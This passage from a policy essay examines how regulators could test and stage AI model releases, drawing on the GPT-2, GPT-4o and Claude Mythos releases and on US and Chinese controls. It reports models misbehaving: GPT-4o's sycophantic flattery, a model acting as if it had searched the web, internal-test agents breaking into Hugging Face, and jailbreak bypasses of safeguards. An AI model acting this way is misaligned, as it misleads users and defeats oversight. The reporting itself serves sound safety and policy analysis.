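*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate, without altering a model, how often it produces rare harmful responses. The model writes many responses in parallel, and each has a weight that determines how much it counts in the estimate. At intervals, the researchers copy responses that seem to be heading toward harm, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights to compensate. For example, if a response with a weight of 0.01 becomes ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.001. The estimate is correct on average even if the researchers choose badly which responses to copy, but bad choices make it less precise.

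Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that some earlier methods often estimate the probability of the rarest outputs as zero because they never find an input that triggers one. Such an estimate can be dangerously reassuring. Another method tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu divide a rare event into more common steps, so that nine steps with a 1-in-10 chance each make a 1-in-a-billion event. On very small models, their method often did best when errors in either direction counted equally. The method that overestimates could do better when underestimates were penalized more heavily, as they should be when an official is deciding whether to approve a dangerous model.

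All these techniques need access to the model's internals, which *Certified Safe* would give to officials. They also need an automatic way to recognize the harm, which is much easier for an offensive sentence than for a hacking campaign that lasts weeks. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately making severe failures more common during a test can itself be dangerous.

### Replaying earlier conversations

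*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler way to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. The OpenAI researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information and have the new model write the next response. Because the conversations come from ordinary ChatGPT users, the method doesn't rely on a vetted group, and the test is harder for the model to recognize.

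The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 percent of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it predicted only 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The study also found no evidence that the simulation was more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

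Replaying old conversations can't reliably detect very rare harms. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10 percent. Old conversations may also fail to reveal dangers from a new model's tools.

### Red teaming as an enriched trial

Drug researchers sometimes enroll patients who are especially likely to have the event they are studying, such as a heart attack, because the trial then needs fewer people. This is called enrichment. Red teaming similarly finds failures faster, because testers are far more likely than ordinary users to make the model fail, but it doesn't show how common those failures will be in ordinary use.

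Suppose a red team makes 10,000 attempts to get around a model's safeguards and 20 succeed, a rate of 1 in 500. If 1 in 1,000 public sessions is an equally skilled attack, the safeguards will fail in 1 of every 500,000 sessions, but if only 1 in a million is, that falls to 1 in 500 million. Importance sampling is also a form of enrichment, but researchers can calculate how much more likely they made each harmful answer, while nobody knows the corresponding figure for a red team.

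Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with tests built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For the types of harmful content that both methods covered, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of large changes 92 percent of the time, while the tests did so 54 percent of the time, little better than chance.

When the concern is deliberate misuse, a regulator may not need to know how often a model's safeguards fail. An attacker who finds a reliable way around them can reuse it and share it, so one red-team success can justify delaying a release. A red-team exercise that finds nothing is harder to interpret. As Jones and colleagues point out, a search for bad behavior can miss it by looking in the wrong place, and can also find failures too rare to happen in practice.

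### Near misses and surrogate endpoints

Officials can also count less serious events that might lead to a catastrophe, such as a model trying to get past an access control:

rate of catastrophe = rate of near misses × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

Suppose a limited release has 100 near misses in a million sessions, or about 1 in 10,000. If 1 in 1,000 near misses would become a catastrophe, the catastrophe rate is about 1 in 10 million sessions. The release provides good evidence of the near-miss rate but almost none of the share that would become catastrophes. If a catastrophe would require several safeguards to fail, officials might multiply their failure rates, but the result would be too low if one cause could disable them all.

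Drug regulators have long experience with this problem. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure or tumor size, that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Using one can give researchers results years earlier, but those results can be misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart-attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

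A developer could make a similar mistake by training a model to produce fewer near misses. The model might become safer, or it might only stop doing the particular things the developer counts. Schwarzer and Niekum had to check for this when they trained models not to reveal a password, because their risk score was based only on the first token of the reply. The training could have taught the models to reveal the password later. Before training, a model revealed it in 388 of 8,064 longer replies, and in 170 of those it did so only after the first token. After training, it never did.

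Near misses are most useful when someone investigates why they happened. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones for the motives behind the behavior, ideally with independent researchers. Investigators can find, for example, that a confusing instruction caused a near miss or that only luck prevented serious damage.

### Which harms need a different kind of evidence

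A limited release can reveal some harms and put an upper limit on how likely others are. For the rest, officials need a safety case that doesn't depend on the absence of observed harm.

| Harm | What a limited release can do | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent mistakes in ordinary work | Reveal them | Monitoring after general release |
| Rare mistakes that affect one user at a time | Put an upper limit on their rate | Replayed conversations and rare-event estimates |
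| Damage that takes years to appear | Reveal very little | Long follow-up and direct inspection of the model's work |
| Misuse by members of the public | Reveal very little, because of vetting | Red teaming and estimates of what attackers could gain |
| Harmful cooperation among many copies | Reveal it only at the scale of the release | Contained tests with gradually increasing numbers of copies |
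| A flaw that makes every copy fail | Reveal it only if the trigger occurs | Tests of the model and safeguards that don't share its weaknesses |
| A single event that would be a catastrophe | Reveal only possible warning signs | A case that the model can't cause it or that other barriers would stop it |

The clearest safety case is still that the model is unable to cause the harm. Once a model can complete the essential steps toward a harm, the developer needs a case based on the model's behavior and safeguards. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made broadly this kind of argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models "very low, but not fully negligible". Such an argument can use evidence that a count would leave out, but its conclusion depends on judgment.

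Better data could settle some of the disagreements. Developers could publish the rate of attempted misuse during a limited release and after general release, which would show how much vetting affects that rate. They could also register forecasts of rare failures before a release and compare them with the failures observed over billions of sessions. Records from many customers would show whether failures cluster on the same inputs or dates.

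The link between near misses and catastrophes will be the hardest to measure. A shared database could record how far each incident got, which safeguard stopped it and whether the others would have worked. Over time, these records would show how often safeguards fail together in less serious cases. Using that rate to estimate the risk of a catastrophe would still require an argument that the same safeguards would work against a more capable model.

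## What companies' own staged releases caught and missed

Companies have released AI models in stages without a regulator requiring it. Three of those releases left enough evidence to compare: OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, an update to its GPT-4o in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Three cases are too few to show how often staged release works, and most of the evidence comes from the two companies, which chose what to report.

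A stage can give the developer evidence about whether a wider release is safe. It can also give other people time to prepare for what the model can do, for example by fixing software that it could attack. That extra time can make a stage worthwhile even if the developer learns nothing new about the model.

### GPT-2, released in four sizes

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained four versions, with 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally wrote better. It feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media, so at first it published only the smallest. It published the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million-parameter version in August and the largest in November.

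*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, gives two purposes for the nine-month delay. The delay was meant to let OpenAI study each model size before publishing the next. It was also meant to give researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to become more skeptical of what it read.

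Anyone could download a version of GPT-2 once OpenAI had published it. Four research groups studied the larger versions before publication, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. One group, at Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. OpenAI reported scores of 6.07 for the version with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for the one with 774 million and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI became more willing to publish the largest version because the last increase was small. Another group, at the Middlebury Institute, found that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda.

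OpenAI also built a detector that recognized about 95 percent of the largest version's writing, but had estimated in August that a working system would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. If 1 in 100 articles on a website were machine-written, and a detector correctly classified 95 percent of both machine-written and human articles, then among 10,000 articles it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human ones. People would have written 84 percent of the flagged articles.

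OpenAI watched public forums and saw people discuss misuse, but it found no strong evidence that anyone had gone further. This was a weak test because state-backed groups are hard to observe, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge, and OpenAI had no records of what people did with the copies of the model they downloaded.

OpenAI got better evidence of misuse from GPT-3, which customers used through its servers from 2020. According to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 for purposes, such as spam for dubious medical products, that ranged much wider than the disinformation it had focused on. This shows how easily researchers can look for the wrong harm, though it doesn't prove that people misused GPT-2, a different model, in the same ways.

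Other developers limited how much time OpenAI could gain by releasing GPT-2 in stages. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and others released larger models before November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

A regulator could have made OpenAI state in advance which findings would stop the next release. OpenAI had said only that a partner's research or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan. A regulator could also have chosen the early testers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose them, partly so that testers need not fear losing access if they report unflattering results. But requiring approval only for OpenAI's models would not have kept the technology from the public, since students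 at Brown University published a similar model while OpenAI was still withholding its largest one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, which had 500 million weekly users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the checks the company made first. It ran the new version on sets of test questions, and experienced staff talked to it. Separate safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly checked whether the model might help malicious users. Finally, a small number of ordinary users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

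The update did well on the test questions and the users seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users and released the update to everyone on April 24 and 25.

The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had discussed this risk for some time, but its launch checks did not test for it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's rules for model behavior had an entire section against sycophancy.

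The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault. Training for the update had added a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, which OpenAI believes helped make the model more agreeable. The trial also counted thumbs-up ratings, so it partly measured what the training had rewarded. A larger trial would have measured the model's popularity more precisely but could still have missed the flattery. The test of the heart drugs was similarly misleading, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but raised the death rate.

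By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong with the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours, and the episode lasted about five days. OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly because the model ran on the company's own servers. OpenAI's account gives no estimate of how many users the update harmed.

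Many of the gates in current proposals would not have stopped this update. Amodei would limit the government's veto to four dangers, and sycophancy is not one of them. The update was also too small to have crossed a compute threshold. Even a regulator that reviewed every update against a list of agreed tests would have approved this one if the list had no test for sycophancy.

A more useful rule would have required OpenAI to test each update against its own published standards and to resolve its testers' doubts before launch. OpenAI has since promised much of this, saying it would add sycophancy tests, let behavior problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and sometimes offer an early version to volunteers. A regulator could make those promises binding, but it would take a lot of work for the regulator to review every update, and a company can usually reverse this kind of fault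 within days.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but kept it from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Through Project Glasswing, the company let 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, use the model, along with more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

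On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the restricted stage, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many worked in fields the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and health care. The restricted stage ended on June 9, when the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use.

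Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report, states that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May 22. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, with these results by late May:

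| Stage of the work | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | About 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed about 14 percent of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported. The company pointed out that many reports were recent, that the industry normally allows 90 days before publishing a flaw, and that some fixes go unannounced. It also conceded that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

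Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, criticized the company for withholding details of the flaws and asking people to trust it. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, because publishing a flaw helps attackers until someone fixes it. For some flaws, it published a hash of the details, which can later prove what it knew when it published the hash but doesn't let outsiders judge how serious the flaw is.

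The slow start does not fully explain the low number of repairs. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 appeared in Anthropic's public ledger and 202 had been fixed. Some findings may have been minor or mistaken, but most had not reached the people who could fix them.

### How strong was the evidence about Mythos?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published two days after the general launch, distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of one. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

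The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by twenty-one major organizations was 142 percent above their 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had greatly increased spending on the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's main advantages in this work were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious. Those advantages matter when people can't check reports fast enough.

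A regulator could have settled much of this question by having Anthropic randomly assign similar software projects to Mythos Preview or an older model, with the same budget for each. Reviewers would then have checked the findings without knowing which model produced them. Mozilla's before-and-after figures are suggestive, but they come from different versions of Firefox.

The restricted stage also showed little about how the public would misuse such a model, because the partners were defenders. Anthropic tested the safeguards for general release separately. Participants in an outside bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on attempts and found no universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets around the safeguards. Anthropic reported at the launch that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test.

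On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built the robust safeguards a general release would need and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later, it judged its safeguards robust enough. It said it had been improving them for months, so the change may have been justified, but it had not published a standard that outsiders could use to check. An approval gate would have required it to show a regulator what had changed.

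### Did the restricted stage buy time?

The restricted stage lasted 63 days, so a flaw that Anthropic reported on the first day would still have had 27 days left in the usual 90-day disclosure period when the general release began. But Fable 5's safeguards passed cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, so the release did not give everyone the full ability to attack software, and defenders kept some of their advantage for as long as the safeguards held.

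Tech Brew (2026) reported that a group on the chat service Discord gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview during its restricted stage. The group got in on April 7, the day the model was announced, and before the US government's cybersecurity agency had access. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, and Anthropic said it had no evidence that the intrusion had affected its own systems.

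The Discord group could use Mythos Preview but didn't get a copy of it, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. A leak of the model's weights could have ended the stage altogether. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers in 2022, before a planned release of the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later. A regulator could have inspected contractors' access before the Mythos Preview stage began.

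Competitors also shortened the time available. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) had already reported outside tests suggesting OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as powerful as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. Epoch AI found GPT-5.5 clearly weaker at exploits, and noted that some comparisons had used an early, less capable version of Mythos Preview. Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) took the view that, by June 26, Western cybersecurity agencies believed nobody could still restrict such abilities to well-meaning users.

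The stage probably gave useful time to large organizations that could repair their own software, such as Mozilla. It helped volunteer maintainers and organizations outside the program much less. Even a finished repair protects only the people who install it. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out that a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, which endangers every system not yet updated.

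Suppose attackers will have a similar model in 180 days. A defender needs 5 days to find a flaw, 30 to check and report it, 14 to fix it and 60 to get most users to install the fix. That takes 109 days and leaves 71 to spare. If a backlog stretches checking and reporting to 120 days, the work takes 199 days and attackers get their model before most users have the fix. More reviewers could save months, while halving the time to find the flaw would save less than 3 days.

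### Designing a stage for one purpose or the other

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls Project Glasswing a "differential access program" because it gave some groups access before others. This is a good way to give defenders time to fix vulnerabilities, but the groups that can fix the most are usually a poor sample of the public. A regulator would therefore need different rules for releases meant to give defenders time and releases meant to test how the public will use a model.

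| | Stage to gather evidence | Stage to buy time |
|---|---|---|
| **Early users** | People who resemble later users, plus skilled testers | People who can repair what the model threatens |
| **Main measure** | Failures, compared with those of another model | Repairs that users have installed |
| **Reason to end it** | The planned tests have given a clear answer | The most important repairs are in place, or rival models have removed the advantage |
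| **Main danger** | Measuring the wrong thing | A leak, or a similar release by someone else |

A developer can pursue both purposes at once with separate groups, as Anthropic did when it hired outsiders to attack Fable 5's safeguards while its partners repaired software. If the safeguards fail, the regulator can refuse general release however many repairs the partners have made. If the safeguards pass but most of the serious flaws remain open, the regulator has to decide whether waiting longer would lead to more repairs or only give rivals time to catch up. For Mythos Preview, that decision would have depended on how fast people could check and fix the flaws the model had already found.

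## How government release controls have worked in practice

No government has yet used the full sequence of checks that supporters of staged approval want, but two have controlled releases in other ways. In 2026, the United States held back two companies' leading models, though no law required approval. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering most AI chatbots to the public.

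### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary review

On May 6, 2026, as officials responded to Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, Kevin Hassett told Fox Business that the White House was studying an executive order on new AI models. He said models that might create vulnerabilities would reach the public "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Federal News Network, *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, 2026). Taken literally, that would have put the burden of proof on developers. The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted the idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

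Officials drafted a much weaker order. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe a leaked version with a voluntary review and a 90-day window before release. The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony on May 21, then canceled it about three hours before, when some executives were already flying to Washington. President Trump said he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. David Sacks had called him that morning to object to the order, but Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies had just asked for mandatory testing.

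Trump signed an order on June 2. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the May draft nearly identical, but the review period had fallen from 90 days to 30. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to set up the following process within 60 days:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models".
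2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days of government access would come before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and S&P Global (2026) instead describe them as the days before public release. The order sets no length for the partner stage. If the government took 30 days and the partners another 60, the public would wait 90 days, as long as the window in the draft that Trump had refused to sign.

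The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This provision leaves in place the powers that agencies hold under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

Developers can decline the review, but the NSA judges their models regardless. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that a company cannot see or contest the benchmark behind that judgment (Breaking Defense, 2026). Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold. But it also means that outside researchers can't check whether the benchmark measures the right abilities, and a company that disagrees with its result has little evidence to dispute it. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that is dangerous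 because it could help someone make a pathogen might never qualify for review.

### Fable 5 goes on sale and disappears

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after the order and well before the new review process existed. The two products use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected defenders.

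According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organizations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic warned at the launch that people would find narrower ways around the safeguards, and would probably find a universal one eventually.

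Researchers at Amazon reported such a bypass, and their report reached the government. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

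Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the next two and a half weeks. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that they could identify the software flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating an attack, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed nothing that made Fable 5 unusually dangerous. The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but other laboratories could repeat the comparison if they had the report.

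Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

The government restored access in two steps. On June 26 it let approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. A few sites had reported a return on June 18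 or 19, but Tech Jack Solutions (2026) corrected its own report on June 22, while the models were still offline.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, lend staff and computing power to official testers, and quickly report serious jailbreaks. DW reports that Lutnick's final letter also cited the company's agreement to look for and address security risks.

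### Was the bypass a fault that testing missed?

Fable 5 had undergone thousands of hours of testing, but the government learned of a bypass within three days of the launch. That fits the known limits of red teaming. However, the testers had mainly been looking for a universal jailbreak, and the Amazon report did not describe one. An approval process that used the same tests would probably have approved Fable 5.

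Whether it should have done so depends on how serious a bypass has to be. If any bypass at all were disqualifying, no current model could pass. Anthropic says that a recall on such grounds, applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new releases. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has begun to draft a scale that scores a bypass on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools already allow;
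- how many different kinds of attack it works for;
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily other people could discover it.

As Anthropic describes it, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first of these. A regulator could adopt a scale like this before a release and state which scores would require a fix, a warning or a withdrawal. Companies shouldn't have the final say over those cutoffs, because lenient ones would help them avoid recalls.

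The withdrawal was quick because the model ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Restoring access took much longer, even though the company and the government were both working on it. The order was also too broad for its purpose. It was aimed at foreign nationals but cut off American customers too, and for two weeks the defenders for whom Anthropic had built Mythos 5 could not use it.

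### The law behind the letter

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export license. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department cited two powers. The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second covers items that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

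According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department took two unprecedented steps. It treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology, and it treated use over the internet as an export. The department had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software generally isn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it didn't already have it. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

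The process was minimal even for an emergency. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, and Just Security noted that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. He denied that a phone call had prompted it and said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models through CAISI. If CAISI thought as highly of the original safeguards as Anthropic reports, the public still lacks an explanation for the shutdown.

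Drug law also lets an official suspend an approved product immediately, but only if it poses an imminent hazard. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, but objected that this use of power was neither transparent nor based on technical facts.

A quick private order might still be right if officials learn of a real danger that attackers could exploit within hours, because publishing the details would make things worse. That is a reason to keep the technical evidence secret for a while, but the government could still have published its legal basis and given the company a deadline for a decision.

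### The GPT-5.6 delay

By the time Mythos 5 came back, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), its June 26 announcement, the company said it had told the government who was in the small group of early users. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders. OpenAI's own tests had placed the model below its "Critical" level for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not build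 a complete attack by itself.

CAISI then carried out more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 the company announced that the model would go on general sale two days later. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", but a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted", and said that companies decide for themselves when to release a model.

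Both descriptions are partly true. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but the government had just forced a competitor's newest models off the market, which gave OpenAI good reason to treat a request as a requirement. Kessler made this connection himself at the July hearing, saying that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if developers did not follow the voluntary route.

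The limited stage lasted 13 days, far less than drug review, and probably did the public little harm. Its benefit is harder to judge. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking with officials, whose technical ability he called impressive. This is favorable evidence from someone who disliked the delay. But without a list of the changes, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found dangers that OpenAI had missed or suggested changes the company already planned to make.

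The review concerned the release, but OpenAI's more serious failure that month happened during internal testing. Around July 10, a day after GPT-5.6 went on sale, agents in those tests began to break into Hugging Face.

### A finished framework that the public can't read

The order required the voluntary framework by August 1, and the White House said it had met the deadline. On August 4, officials went over the document with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Three sources told Axios that only participating companies would learn the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and argued that secret, voluntary rules could not govern such an important technology.

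Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the White House told developers in August that the program would exclude open-weight models. A check before release matters most for these models because nobody can withdraw them afterward. Competition from Chinese open-weight models may have made officials reluctant to burden American ones. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to every commercial model but declined to name the participating companies, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

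Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that by early September, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on October 13 that the framework was still unpublished. Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system and notes that the public did not know which models it covered or whether participating companies could share their models with foreign governments.

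Releases have continued in the meantime. On September 3, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking. It gave the model to a limited set of organizations first and planned to offer it to paying users within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had slowed the launch to add safety tests, and it kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Because the framework is secret, the public can't check whether a launch like this met its terms.

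The testing center, CAISI, may also have been told to stop publishing its test results on frontier models, according to reports cited in a June letter from the Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter* (2026). If the reports are true, the government is giving up the shared knowledge that supporters expect from required testing.

### China's assessment and registration

China's system has a published rulebook and a longer record. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. They require a security assessment and registration for public services that could influence opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes most general chatbots. A provider goes through four steps:

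1. It checks its training data and its model's answers against a technical standard, or hires someone else to do so, and writes a report.
2. It sends the report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labeling data. Officials can question the model themselves.
3. The provincial office forwards the application to the national agency for a final review.
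4. The national agency publishes the service's name and registration number.

Chinese law calls the main procedure a filing rather than a license, but companies wait for clearance before they open a chatbot to the public. Baidu, for example, opened its Ernie Bot to everyone on August 31, 2023, after receiving clearance. A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model usually needs only a simpler local registration. The American and Chinese governments have both avoided the word "license", but in both countries the consequences for a company that proceeds without clearance matter more than the procedure's name.

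The technical standard of February 2024 lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, along with violence and pornography. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The main numerical requirements are these:

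| What the provider tests | Minimum size | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 randomly chosen items | At least 96 percent acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Harmless questions on sensitive subjects | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5 percent refused |

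The requirement in the last row limits the regulator's second kind of error, because a provider can't pass by making its model refuse everything that sounds political. An American regulator could apply the same idea to requests about biology or computer security, where Fable 5's new classifier blocks more harmless work than the old one did.

By the end of 2024, the Chinese agency had registered 302 services, 238 of them that year, and local offices had registered another 105 apps and features. The national total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. The agency registered about 20 services a month in 2024, while American critics doubted that CAISI could review six models in three months. It can move this fast partly because providers do most of the testing and the test questions are fairly easy to grade. A serious study of whether a model can help a beginner in a laboratory takes far more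 work.

Registration has not stopped Chinese developers from competing. Nextgov describes companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot as releasing increasingly capable models at lower cost. This weakens the claim that any check before release must ruin an AI industry, though it doesn't show how much faster those companies would have moved without registration.

Only one of the three arrangements combines required tests with a veto, as approval regulation does:

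| | US voluntary review | US export-control letter | Chinese registration |
|---|---|---|---|
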